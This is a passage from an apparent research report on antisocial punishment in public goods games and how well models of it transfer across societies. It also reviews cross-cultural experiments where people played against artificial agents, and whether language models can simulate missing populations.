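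Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each give 20 tokens and Dan gives nothing. Dan earns 44 tokens and the others earn 24 each. Dan then spends one token to fine Ana three. As in the earlier example of competition, his lead over Ana grows by two tokens and his leads over Ben and Chloe each shrink by one, so L stays at 60. Nobody is ahead of Dan, so E stays at zero. His utility therefore falls by exactly 1, the token he spent, whatever a and b are, even if b is negative and Dan enjoys being ahead.

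The theory does much better with fines on free riders. If Ana and Ben each spend one token to fine Dan, they have 23 tokens, Chloe has 24 and Dan has 38. If Chloe joins in, she loses a token, but Dan's lead over her falls from 14 to 12 and she is no longer one token ahead of Ana and Ben. Her utility changes by

−1 + 2a/3 + 2b/3,

so she gains by joining if a + b is greater than 1.5. If only one of the others fines Dan, a + b has to exceed 3, and if neither does, she loses by fining him however envious she is.

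Fehr and Schmidt suggest a rough distribution of the weights, based mainly on ultimatum games. They set a at 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.5 for 30 per cent, 1 for 30 per cent and 4 for 10 per cent. They set b at 0 for 30 per cent, 0.25 for 30 per cent and 0.6 for 40 per cent. If the most envious people also feel the most guilt, 40 per cent of people have an a + b above 1.5. A model with these weights could predict a good deal of punishment of free riding, but Dan would still have no reason to fine Ana in it.

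### When inequity aversion does predict fines on contributors

Dan's calculation changes if he expects fines himself, because it then depends on where he expects to finish. The table shows this for one deduction point in a group of four, assuming that the point doesn't change who is ahead of whom.

| Where the punisher expects to finish | Change in the punisher's utility |
|---|---|
| Ahead of the target and both other players | −1 |
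| Behind the target, ahead of both others | −1 + 2(a + b)/3 |
| Behind the target, ahead of one other | −1 + (a + b)/3 |
| Behind the target and both others | −1 |

A low contributor loses more than 1 if he expects to finish ahead of his target but behind someone else. He therefore has a reason to fine a contributor only if he expects to finish behind that contributor but ahead of someone else.

This could happen in the earlier example group, in which Ana gave 20 tokens, Ben and Chloe 14 each, and Dan 6. If Dan expects two points from Ana and one each from Ben and Chloe, he expects to finish with 23.6 tokens, behind Ben and Chloe with 26.6 but ahead of Ana with 19.6. Fining Ben then raises Dan's utility if a + b exceeds 3, which in the assumed distribution only the 10 per cent with a = 4 can reach. This is antisocial punishment, because Ben gave more than Dan did. Dan still has no reason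 to fine Ana, the most generous member. The exception doesn't arise when three equal contributors fine a free rider equally, because he finishes either ahead of all of them or behind all of them.

Thöni (2013), in *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment*, describes another reason people might punish cooperators. Someone who pays to fine a free rider may end up with less than contributors who don't pay, and may fine them too to keep up. In one of his examples, which uses the rules of the 2008 experiment, the punisher gave 9 tokens and the others gave 0, 11 and 20. With a = 4 and b = 0.6, the punisher takes 16 tokens from the free rider and 5 from the player who gave 11, so that all three finish with 20. With a = 1, the punisher takes 6 tokens from the free rider and none from the contributors.

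From this reasoning, Thöni derives two conditions that antisocial punishment should meet if inequity aversion causes it. The highest earner in a group should never punish, and nobody should fine contributors without also fining someone who gave less than they did. He checked both against the data from the 16 participant pools of 2008. In 14 pools, players punished contributors more when they themselves were the top earners than when they were not. Overall, 75.5 per cent of the decisions that included antisocial punishment did not fine a lower contributor, with a range from 57.7 per cent in Riyadh to 93.3 per cent in Boston. The results were similar in the last round alone, when players could no longer influence later behaviour.

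Thöni's proof assumes that everyone willing to punish starts with the same income, so it doesn't cover Dan's fine on Ben, which breaks both conditions. Some of the fines he counts against the theory may therefore be compatible with it, though probably not most, because the exception requires strong envy and a particular pattern of expected fines. Inequity aversion seems to be the wrong model of most antisocial punishment, even in Boston.

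### A wish to lower the target's earnings

The model produces the missing behaviour if the punisher also gains utility worth s tokens for each token the target loses, wherever the two of them stand in the group. A fine costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target, so it changes the punisher's utility by −1 + 3s and is worth imposing if s is greater than 1/3. Dan would then fine Ana even though he is already ahead of everyone. The earlier cancellation disappears because he now cares about her loss itself rather than his average lead over the group.

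*Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences* partly supports such a term. In its experiments, one person could pay to destroy some of another's money. People destroyed more when they were ahead than when they were behind, the opposite of what envy would suggest, and were especially likely to destroy money when both had the same amount. But these effects reversed when the experimenters described equivalent choices as creating money instead of destroying it. With a fixed s, the term depends only on the amounts, so it can't reproduce this reversal.

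The term also makes the model's predictions too extreme. Every deduction point is worth buying if s is above 1/3 and none is if s is below it, so the modelled player buys either the maximum of ten or none. A designer would need to let s shrink as the fine grows, or add randomness to the choice, as Gal and colleagues did for the tile-trading responders. Letting s vary between people and targets would also help, since some players fine only free riders.

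The social value orientation angle from the crossing game has a similar gap, because it cannot be negative and so cannot represent spite. A neural network, by contrast, can learn almost any pattern of fines if its inputs include what the players react to, such as the fines they received in the previous round. So if a network trained to imitate one pool of players fails in another, its training data is the more likely cause.

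### New situations and changed responses

A network can be wrong about new partners in two ways. They may bring about situations that were rare in its training data, or they may respond differently to situations that were common. Suppose players in pool A are rarely in groups that give little, while players in pool B often are. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Decisions made in low-giving groups | Contributors fined in low-giving groups | Contributors fined in high-giving groups | Contributors fined overall |
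|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 5% | 10% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Pool B, if people responded as in A | 60% | 10% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Pool B in fact | 60% | 40% | 15% | 30% |

With 1,000 decisions from pool A, only about 50 come from low-giving groups, and the estimate of the 10 per cent rate will typically be off by about 4 percentage points. With 100,000 decisions, the typical error falls to about 0.4 points. More data from A therefore helps the model predict what people from A would do in the low-giving groups that are common in B. More data helps only with situations that occur in A at least occasionally.

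More data from pool A does not correct the error when people in pool B respond differently. Even a model with exact values for both of pool A's rates will predict that 6.8 per cent of contributors in pool B are fined, 23 percentage points below the true figure.

The 16 participant pools differed both in the situations players faced and in how players responded to them. Groups in Boston contributed far more than groups in Athens, so players in the two cities faced different situations. But antisocial punishment still differed strongly across pools after Herrmann and colleagues controlled for the gap between the punisher's contribution and the punished player's. A larger sample from Boston would therefore not have been enough to model players elsewhere.

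Thöni (2013) found that antisocial punishment followed a similar pattern across the pools, although its level differed hugely. In *Who punishes?*, Talbot Andrews found that people who gave more received less punishment in every pool except Riyadh and Muscat, where there was no significant relationship. In every pool except those two, players who gave 1 to 9 tokens were also more willing than those who gave 10 to 19 to fine someone who gave everything. A model fitted in one city might therefore rank the likely targets correctly in most of the others but predict the number of fines badly.

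### How well models transfer

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) measured the transfer error of models of choices about risk, which is a model's error on people from another pool. (This is Isaiah Andrews, not Talbot Andrews.) They collected data from 44 participant pools in 14 papers, averaging about 2,750 observations per pool. In each observation, a person stated the guaranteed amount of money they considered as good as a given lottery.

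Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues compared two economic theories with two flexible machine-learning methods. Expected utility theory describes a person's attitude to risk with a single number. Cumulative prospect theory uses four, to account for people who treat gains and losses differently and who overweight or underweight probabilities. The machine-learning methods were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which gives the most weight to the training lotteries most similar to the new one.

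When the researchers trained and tested on people from the same pool, both machine-learning methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, but only slightly. The average error of cumulative prospect theory was 1.06 times that of the random forest. The researchers then trained each method on one pool and tested it on another, for every possible pair. Because some pools are harder to predict than others, they divided each transfer error by the lowest error any method achieved when trained on the target pool itself. A ratio of 1 would mean that nothing was lost by using another pool's data.

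For 90% of the pairs, this ratio lay between 1.02 and 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory and between 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. The forest often transferred well, but its worst failures were much larger than the theory's. Training on three pools instead of one reduced this difference. A designer who chose between the two methods by testing them on new people from the same pool would usually have picked the forest, which had the greater risk of a large error elsewhere.

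The reason seems to be that the pools had faced different lotteries, so a model often had to predict choices unlike any in its training data. Thirty of the pools came from a single study, in which 29 had faced the same 27 lotteries and the other had faced 23 of them. Among these 30, the theories and the machine-learning methods had nearly indistinguishable transfer errors.

In a small example from the paper, a model learns that people value an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars. Expected utility theory can fit this exactly, and so can a decision tree that always answers 3. In a second pool, people value the same lottery at 4 dollars, and both models are off by 1 dollar. In a third pool, the lottery pays 20 dollars with probability one tenth and 10 dollars otherwise, and people value it at 11 dollars. The theory predicts about 10.8, but the tree still answers 3. The theory can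 extrapolate to a new lottery because it relates lotteries to one another, but it does no better than the tree when people value the old lottery differently.

Computer scientists call a change in situations covariate shift and a change in responses model shift. The results for lotteries suggest that a good theory protects against covariate shift but not against model shift. To give that protection, the theory must also describe something people in both places have in common. A model based on inequity aversion would extrapolate smoothly to low-giving groups in Athens but would still fail to predict most of the fines on contributors.

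Andrews and colleagues also define a measure, transfer deterioration, that can help a designer tell which failure has occurred. It divides a model's error in the new pool by the error it would have if refitted there. In an invented example, a model fitted in Boston has an error of 1.5 in Muscat. If refitting it on Muscat's data reduces the error to 0.6, the deterioration is 2.5 and the original training data were the main problem. If refitting only reduces the error to 1.4, the deterioration is about 1.07, and either the model's form is wrong or people in Muscat are hard to predict. If a more flexible model fitted in Muscat achieves 0.6, the form is more likely to be the problem.

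A deterioration close to 1 doesn't prove that a model is good, because a theory that leaves out antisocial punishment may do equally badly with either pool's data.

### Giving generously

A wrong prediction harms an agent only if it changes what the agent does, as happens in the next two examples. The examples use invented figures for how people behave, but their payoffs follow the rules of the 2008 experiment.

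Suppose an agent's three partners each give 5 tokens. If the agent gives 20, it earns 0.4 × 35 = 14 tokens before fines. If it also gives 5, it earns 23. Giving 20 therefore loses it 9 tokens in this round, but may persuade the partners to give more later. Say the agent plans to give 20 in the first round and 5 from then on, and correctly expects each partner to respond by giving one extra token in each of the nine remaining rounds. Those 27 extra tokens are worth 10.8 to the agent, more than the 9 it gives up.

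The result depends on how heavily the partners fine the agent. If each partner spends an average of 0.05 points on fining it in the first round, the agent loses 0.45 tokens and earns 13.55. If each spends 1 point, it loses 9 and earns 5. Assuming nobody would have fined it for giving 5, the plan gains 1.35 tokens overall in the first case and loses 7.2 in the second. An agent trained on people who behave as in the first case would carry out the plan among people who behave as in the second.

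These rates are not far from measured ones. The three partners are the top earners in this group. According to Thöni, top earners took an average of 0.26 tokens in Boston and 3.81 in Muscat from each player who had given at least as much as they had. At these rates, the agent would earn about 13.2 tokens in Boston and 2.6 in Muscat. These estimates are rough because the averages cover small differences in contributions as well as large ones.

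Smaller differences between pools can matter too. As calculated earlier, giving an extra token raises the agent's single-round payoff only if it reduces expected fines by more than 0.2 points. Talbot Andrews estimates that in most pools each extra token reduced punishment by 0.05 to 0.10. If that is the reduction per punisher, each extra token lowers the total fines from three partners by 0.15 to 0.30 points. An agent maximizing its current-round payoff should give nothing at the lower end of this range and everything at the upper end. A model could therefore correctly predict that generous people receive fewer fines but still recommend the wrong contribution.

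### Fining a free rider

If the agent spends one token to fine a free rider, it pays that token now and loses three more for every point of retaliation. In return, it receives 0.4 tokens in each later round for every extra token the free rider gives. If the increase lasts until the end of the game, the fine pays when

0.4 × (rise in giving) × (rounds left) > 1 + 3 × (retaliation points expected).

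The table compares the forecast of a model fitted in one pool with what happens in another.

| | Forecast from pool A | Outcome in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the free rider's giving | 1 token | 0.3 tokens |
| Rounds left | 8 | 8 |
| Retaliation | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Benefit to the agent | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Cost to the agent | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Net result | +1.9 | −1.54 |

In this example, the model's error about the free rider's reaction matters more than its error about retaliation. The agent would still gain 0.7 tokens from the fine if the model were wrong only about retaliation, but it would lose 0.34 if the model were wrong only about the rise in the free rider's giving. Low contributors in the 16 pools reacted very differently to fines, so an agent that predicts retaliation accurately could still waste money on fining them.

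An agent that cares about the whole group should be more cautious about fining. Each extra token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's earnings, but each deduction point, including those given in retaliation, destroys 4. With pool A's figures, the group gains 4.8 tokens and loses 4.4, so the fine is barely worthwhile. With pool B's, the group gains 1.44 and loses 6.

### Advice on institutions

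The same errors can affect a whole group if a designer uses the model to recommend rules. Suppose the model was trained only on results from Boston, where adding a punishment stage raised average contributions from 9.3 tokens to 18.0. Students in Athens gave an average of 6.4 tokens without punishment. If the model applies the same increase to them, it will predict 15.1 tokens and recommend fines. In the experiment, students in Athens gave 5.7 tokens when they could fine one another, and they also paid for the fines.

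An adviser trained only on the results from Athens would make the opposite mistake. It would advise students in Boston against a punishment stage, and they would miss an increase of 8.7 tokens. This error would be harder to discover than wrongly recommending fines in Athens, where everyone could see that contributions hadn't risen. The Boston students would never try fines, so nobody would observe how much they would have contributed with them.

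Automated searches for good rules could make errors of the first kind more common. A system like the one in the DeepMind redistribution project compares many possible rules using simulated players and picks the one with the best predicted result. If several rules would work about equally well with real people, the system will tend to pick the one whose benefits the simulation overestimates most. The average prediction error across all the rules would then be lower than the error for the rule it recommends.

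### A test on the 16 participant pools

Researchers could measure the transfer error for antisocial punishment by fitting a predictor on some of the participant pools in Herrmann and colleagues' public data and testing it on the rest. Talbot Andrews and Thöni each reanalysed the data, but neither ran this test. Someone else may have, but we know of no example.

The model would predict how many points one player assigns to another, given everyone's contributions in the current round and what happened in earlier rounds. Researchers would fit it on each pool in turn and test it on each of the others, which gives 240 pairs. They could then fit it on 15 pools and test it on the sixteenth, to see whether more varied training data helps, and by how much. Because Zurich and St. Gallen are both in Switzerland, a test of transfer to a new country should leave both out of the training data whenever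 either is the test pool.

Each transfer error needs a local benchmark, which researchers would get by fitting the same model on some groups from the target pool and testing it on the others. They should put all the decisions from each group of four in either the training data or the test data, because the group's members react to one another. Splitting a group could let the model learn that group's particular history, which would make the benchmark error too low.

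A model that always predicts no fine can have a low average error, because people in most pools rarely fine contributors. Researchers should report the errors for fines on contributors separately and use a score that rewards accurate probabilities. They could also calculate how many tokens an agent would lose by acting on each forecast, since some errors don't change the best action.

To separate the two failures, the test should include several kinds of model: inequity aversion alone, inequity aversion with the extra term s, and a flexible machine-learning method. If inequity aversion alone still does badly after refitting in Muscat, but the version with s does well, the form of the simpler model was the problem. Researchers could separate new situations from changed responses by giving more weight to the training decisions that resemble those in the target pool. Any error that remains when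 the situations match closely would suggest that people respond differently.

Having only 16 pools also limits what such a test can show about a seventeenth. If researchers train on one pool at a time, the method of Andrews and colleagues gives at least a 15/17 probability, or about 88 per cent, that the error for a new pair of pools won't exceed the largest of the 240 errors. If they train on 15 pools at a time, that minimum falls to 1/17, because each training set leaves only one pool for testing. Training on more pools may well produce a better model, but it leaves less evidence about how badly that model could fail.

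Both guarantees assume that the new pool comes from the same distribution as the old ones. All 16 old pools consist of undergraduates, so a good result would support using the model with students in another city, but not with that city's older residents.

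## What happened when people in several countries played against agents?

Three experiments have each paired people from two countries with the same kind of artificial partner. One compared the United States with Lebanon, and two compared the United States with Japan. None of them let players pay to reduce their partner's earnings, so the results show how people treat an agent that trusts or cooperates with them, but not whether they would pay to punish it.

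### A negotiating agent in the United States and Lebanon

In *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures*, Gal, Kraus and colleagues (2011) designed an agent for places where nobody had yet recorded how people respond to computer negotiators. It played one game with each of 209 students in the United States and Lebanon. In a separate study, a version of it negotiated with people in Israel.

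The game was a longer form of tile trading. Each player started with 24 coloured tiles, eight steps from a goal, and gave up a tile of the right colour for each step. A player earned 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each leftover tile, and lost 10 for each square short of the goal. The players took turns proposing exchanges. Once they agreed on one, each decided how many of the promised tiles to send without seeing what the other sent, so a player could accept a deal and then send nothing.

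The agent therefore had to predict how far its partner would keep promises. It estimated the partner's reliability as

r = tiles sent / tiles promised,

and updated the estimate during the game. It also tracked helpfulness, the share of the partner's proposals that offered the agent more tiles than they asked for. It sorted both measures into low, medium and high, with cut-offs at one third and two thirds.

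After the first agreement, the agent always sent everything it had promised, because it had no record of the partner yet and earlier research suggested that early lapses do lasting damage to cooperation. From then on, it sent everything to a highly reliable partner and nothing to an unreliable one. With other partners, the amount depended on which player still needed tiles. The agent also gave more weight to the scores of cooperative partners when it chose its offers, so people who kept their promises got better deals.

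In one game in Lebanon and one in the United States, a student offered the agent two grey tiles for three green ones. The agent accepted both offers, then sent all three tiles to the student in Lebanon and none to the student in the United States. It had no information about where either student lived.

The table shows average scores. When one player could reach the goal alone, the other needed that player's tiles, so the scores within the second and third rows come from different games.

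| Position | Students in Lebanon | Agent in Lebanon | Students in the US | Agent in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players needed tiles | 180 | 160 | 146 | 161 |
| Could reach the goal alone | 206 | 198 | 185 | 202 |
| Needed the other player's tiles | 154 | 120 | 104 | 151 |
| Average | 180 | 159 | 146 | 170 |

The agent beat the American students, who delivered 65 per cent of the benefit they had promised, while the agent delivered 62 per cent in return. It lost to the students in Lebanon, who delivered 92 per cent, while the agent delivered 98 per cent.

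Gal, Kraus and colleagues blame the result in Lebanon on the agent's coarse categories. The agent puts a partner who sends seven of every ten promised tiles in the same category as one who sends all ten, and it responds to both by sending everything it promised. Students in Lebanon who needed the agent's tiles took some advantage of this, delivering 87 per cent of what they had promised and receiving 99 per cent of what the agent had promised.

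Broken promises can't be the whole explanation, though. When both players needed tiles, both delivered 96 per cent of what they had promised, yet the students still finished 20 points ahead because of the terms of the deals. The agent had classified the students as reliable, so it offered them even terms and often accepted proposals that favoured them.

A fixed partner model fitted to the American students would have erred in the other direction, predicting that people in Lebanon deliver about two thirds of what they promise. An agent using it would have withheld tiles from partners who were mostly honest. Nobody tested whether such an agent would have scored more than 159 points. It would have saved some tiles, but the students might have responded by keeping more of theirs.

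Some of the difference between the countries existed before the agent had done anything. The students always made the first proposal, which on average would have given the agent 138 points from the Americans and 99 from the Lebanese. Gal, Kraus and colleagues suggest that the Americans could make generous offers because they didn't intend to send everything they offered. The American students were also three years older on average, and 44 per cent of them were men, compared with 61 per cent in Lebanon. The reported results hold after controlling for gender.

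This was exploitation of a trusting partner, which is different from antisocial punishment. A student who keeps a promised tile gains at least 5 points, while Dan, in the public goods game, pays to take tokens from Ana. Someone in Lebanon who resented the agent's generosity could not spend points to hurt it. The researchers told the students they were playing another person, and paid them a flat fee whatever they scored. The experiment is therefore evidence about how students treat a generous stranger when little is at stake, not about how they would treat a partner they knew to be a machine.

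### Trust in the United States and Japan

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, told participants truthfully whether they faced a person or an AI. They recruited 600 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site in 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study with the same instructions in English. Each participant played a single round of one of two games for real money.

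In the trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. The other game was the prisoner's dilemma. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had when they played one another.

| Percentage who cooperated | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI | US, with a person | US, with an AI |
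|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68 | 79 | 74 | 78 |
| Trust game, second player | 66 | 56 | 75 | 34 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41 | 42 | 49 | 36 |

The second player's choice in the trust game is the most informative because this player already knows that the partner has cooperated. Three quarters of the Americans returned a person's trust, but only a third returned the AI's. They weren't expecting the AI to behave badly, since it had just trusted them.

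The paper describes this exploitation of cooperative agents as absent in Japan, but the data don't support so strong a claim. Japanese second players also cooperated less often with the AI than with a person, by 10 percentage points, though the difference wasn't significant. When Karpus and colleagues combined second players with those in the prisoner's dilemma who expected cooperation, 69 per cent of the Japanese participants cooperated with a person and 61 per cent with the AI. They calculated that the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

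The evidence for a smaller gap in Japan is stronger, at least for the trust game. In the United States, the odds that a second player would cooperate with the AI were 0.17 times the odds of cooperating with a person, compared with 0.65 times in Japan. The Japanese ratio is about 3.9 times the American one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 10.6. In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding interval ran from 0.5 to 5.9, so that game alone doesn't establish a difference between the countries.

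Guilt may be part of the reason. After seeing the outcome, participants rated several emotions from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited a cooperative AI, guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5, while people in Japan felt about equally guilty whether they had exploited a person or an AI.

These ratings come only from people who chose to exploit their partner. Anyone who would have felt very guilty may have cooperated instead, so the averages probably understate how much guilt people expected to feel. The effect of partner type on guilt differed significantly between the countries (p = 0.031), but not after controlling for age, gender and other characteristics (p = 0.072). Karpus and colleagues treat guilt as a possible explanation and accept that their evidence for it is only correlational.

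An agent that moves first in the trust game earns an average of 70p points by trusting, where p is the probability that the second player cooperates, and 30 by stopping, so trusting earns more when p is above 43 per cent. A partner model fitted to Americans playing one another would forecast 75 per cent cooperation and an average of 52.5 points. Against Americans who know that it is an AI, the agent would get 23.8, less than the 30 from stopping. For Japan, the same procedure gives a forecast of 46.2 points and an outcome of 39.2, so trusting is still the better choice.

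American second players' behaviour changed by 41 percentage points when an AI replaced their human partner, while the two countries differed by 9 points in how they treated people. A partner model can therefore fail because the people in its training data were playing with other people, even if those people came from the right country. The clones of Overcooked players and the norms from the crossing game both came from recordings of people playing with one another.

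Both samples predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and people may treat an AI differently now that many of them use one regularly. Nobody received the points that the AI earned, either. Karpus and colleagues point out that real agents usually work for someone, and that this may change how people treat them.

### A familiar face

The participants' country made no difference in the third experiment. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) had 468 people in the United States and 477 in Japan play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was a machine, but the partner was always the same program, which defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move.

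The partner had a virtual face that looked typical of either the United States or Japan. When the face looked foreign to them, participants cooperated in 41 per cent of rounds with a supposed person and 34 per cent with a supposed machine (p = 0.042). When it looked like a face from their own country, they treated the two alike. The face's expressions had a larger effect. Participants cooperated in about 45 per cent of rounds when the face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting them, and in about 29 per cent when it showed regret after mutual cooperation and joy after exploiting them. With the friendlier expressions, participants cooperated with the supposed machine about as often as with the supposed person, even when its face looked foreign.

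de Melo and Terada conclude that a familiar face can remove the bias against machines. That is less certain than it looks, because they analysed familiar and foreign faces separately and did not report a test of whether the bias differed between them. From the published averages and standard errors, the two biases differ by roughly 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.5. A difference that large would turn up by chance in about one experiment in seven.

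The result for foreign faces held for both countries, with no sign that the Japanese participants were kinder to machines than the Americans. That conflicts with what Karpus and colleagues found. Both teams recruited from the same Japanese site, so the disagreement more likely comes from the games than from the participant pools. A program that begins by defecting may provoke people whatever its label, and over 20 rounds they respond to its moves as well as its label. In the trust game, by contrast, second players made one choice about a partner who had already trusted them. The Japanese result that Karpus and colleagues reported may therefore be specific to single encounters with a cooperative agent.

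### Lower cooperation with machines

Researchers call people's lower willingness to cooperate with machines the machine penalty. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports that people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew an AI was making their partner's decisions, but behaved normally when they weren't sure.

An agent can't avoid the penalty just by being generous. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in three Chinese cities play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the students had a new partner and exchanged messages with them. The agents ran on GPT-4, with instructions to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The fair agents aimed to balance both players' interests while slightly favouring their own.

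Students cooperated about as much with fair agents as with other students, even though the fair agents occasionally promised to cooperate and then defected. Students cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, which almost always cooperated and kept their promises, and less still with the selfish ones. Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises, but the researchers didn't assign the number of broken promises at random, so this doesn't show that breaking promises increases cooperation.

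The main results were the same when students knew only that the partner might be a machine or a human. This suggests that some of them took advantage of unconditional generosity whether they thought it came from a machine or a human. Among students who played with cooperative agents, some expected other participants to exploit the agents and others expected them to reciprocate. Wang and colleagues caution against generalising from Chinese university students to other cultures.

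The penalty may be smaller in groups. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people played a public goods game with a program labelled either human or AI. Under both labels, contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40 over ten rounds. Groups whose program was labelled human gave only a few tokens more. Players received anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, so they couldn't single out one member for worse treatment, as players in the 2008 experiment could.

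### Punishing a machine

There is little direct evidence on whether people punish machines as they would punish people. De Melo and Terada describe a brain-imaging study of the ultimatum game in which unfair offers from people produced stronger activity in the anterior insula, a region associated with negative emotions, than unfair offers from machines did. Rejecting an unfair offer is a form of costly punishment, so a weaker emotional reaction to machines might mean fewer rejections, but brain activity is only indirect evidence of that.

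In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) used a setting closer to the one in which antisocial punishment occurs. Nearly 2,000 people played a repeated public goods game in which they could reward or punish one another. Either option alone raised cooperation with partners whom people assumed to be machines, but it stayed below the level with assumed humans. Offering both options removed the gap. This result doesn't show how often people fined partners who had contributed generously.

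The earlier paper *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why anybody would fine a machine. It reports five studies with 7,917 people, in which bots or people could play the roles of those who needed help, gave it or punished. Participants didn't think that bots want money, but believed that bots behave as if they do because of their programming. Someone who fines a contributor to make them give more could therefore expect a fine to work on a bot too.

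How people treat a machine also depends on who receives its earnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* measured how far people help those who have helped them and harm those who have harmed them. Neither tendency differed between human and machine partners when a human received the machine's earnings. Differences appeared when no human received them, or when participants had no information about who did.

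No published experiment appears to have measured antisocial punishment of artificial agents in more than one society. It is unknown whether students in Muscat or Athens would fine a generous agent as often as students there fined generous students in 2008.

### How knowing that the partner is a machine might change the result

Lower cooperation with machines doesn't by itself predict more fines on them. A player who doesn't care about the machine has a reason to exploit it, which earns money, but no reason to fine it, which costs money.

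In the model with the extra term s, each deduction point changes the punisher's utility by −1 + 3s, where s is positive for people who want to hurt the target and negative for people who care about it. If indifference to machines halved everyone's s, a player with s = 0.5 toward a person would have s = 0.25 toward a machine. That player gains 0.5 from each point spent on fining a person but would lose 0.25 from each point spent on fining a machine. The player would therefore not fine machines, and antisocial punishment would fall. Cooperation would fall too, because people with a negative s would care less about a machine than about a person.

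Now suppose people are hostile to machines, and that this adds 0.2 to everyone's s. A player with s = 0.2 wouldn't fine a person, but would gain 0.2 from each point spent fining a machine. Cooperation falls in this case too, while antisocial punishment rises. Most experiments on the machine penalty measured only cooperation, so their results fit either account.

Somewhat more evidence supports indifference. Americans felt little guilt about exploiting an AI, and people seem to react less strongly to unfair offers from machines. A machine's generosity may also be less likely to make others look mean. However, de Melo and Terada argue that people treat machines as outsiders by default, and distrust of outsiders is one suggested motive for antisocial punishment. That motive seems to matter mainly between rival groups. Low guilt could also increase fines if guilt keeps some people from punishing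 a generous person.

If an agent's earnings go to nobody, people's knowing that it is a machine would more likely reduce antisocial punishment than increase it, though we can have little confidence in this. But when an agent bargains for a company or a private person, taking its tokens hurts someone. If people treat such an agent much as they would treat its owner, the punishment rates measured between humans, including the high ones in Muscat and Athens, are a better guide to how people will punish it.

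The size of the effect could also vary between societies. Knowing that the partner was an AI mattered much more to American than to Japanese second players in the trust game, but it mattered equally to both nationalities in de Melo and Terada's experiment. A correction for machines estimated in Boston might therefore be wrong in Muscat, just as a punishment rate estimated in Boston might be.

Researchers could test this directly with Rand and Nowak's one-round game, in which players set their fines for each contribution level in advance. They could run it in one city where antisocial punishment was rare in 2008 and one where it was common. Each participant would be randomly assigned one of three targets: a person, an agent whose earnings go to nobody, or an agent that earns for a person. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) uses a similar design for bargaining,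 with one condition in which the AI's earnings may affect another participant.

If 30 per cent of participants would fine a generous person and 20 per cent would fine a generous machine, the test would need about 290 people per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Three conditions in each of two cities would require about 1,740 people, more than took part in the 2008 experiment. Testing whether the drop is larger in one city than in the other would require considerably more people.

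## Can language models stand in for the missing populations?

Testing whether people fine machines would take well over a thousand participants in two cities alone, and in most countries nobody has measured antisocial punishment even between humans. Some researchers propose filling these gaps with simulated participants. A designer prompts a language model to play as people from the missing population would, or fine-tunes it on related records, and collects as many games as needed. The designer could then fit a partner model to those games or use the language model itself as the partner model.

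### Profiles of six small-scale societies

In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) used a language model to simulate members of six societies, including the Hadza, the Tsimané and the Yanomami. For each society, their program ran a Google search, collected text from the pages it found and passed the most relevant parts to a language model, which wrote a cultural profile. They then gave GPT-3.5 the profile and instructed it to answer as a representative member of that society. It accepted or refused splits of a day's wage in the dictator and ultimatum games, repeating each task 100 times.

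The simulated societies differed significantly from one another (p < 0.001). The Machiguenga and Tsimané cooperate mainly within the family, and their simulated versions were more selfish than those of the Aché, who share their catch. Where human data exist, González Bonorino and colleagues describe the simulations' resemblance to them as qualitative.

The significance test shows that different profiles produce different answers, but it doesn't show whether those answers are close to the human ones. The 100 repetitions also come from one profile, so their spread reflects the model's randomness rather than differences among 100 people. Researchers had already published ultimatum game results for five of the six societies, and these may have been in the model's training data or in the web pages used for the profiles. There were no such results for the Yanomami, which rules out that problem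 but also means nobody can check the model's answers for them. González Bonorino and colleagues propose the method for planning experiments and generating hypotheses, not for replacing human participants, and their results support that more modest use.

### Predicting behaviour under new rules

The case for simulation is stronger when researchers already have records of how people play. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* in *Nature* in 2026. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, tested whether such predictions stay accurate when the rules change. They used the large public goods experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, in which the effect of one rule often depended on another. For example, longer games helped punishment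 work, but how much they helped depended on whether players could communicate.

A language model read the records of 3,691 participants in 366 games and rated each person on features such as how well they understood the rules. A second model then simulated new games, giving each simulated player the profile of one real participant. The most useful feature was how sharply someone cut their contributions after others free rode or caused conflict.

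Na and colleagues compared the simulations with 250 games played by new participants under 40 sets of rules that were absent from the earlier games. They scored each simulation as

S = 100 × (D₀ − D) / (D₀ − D_h),

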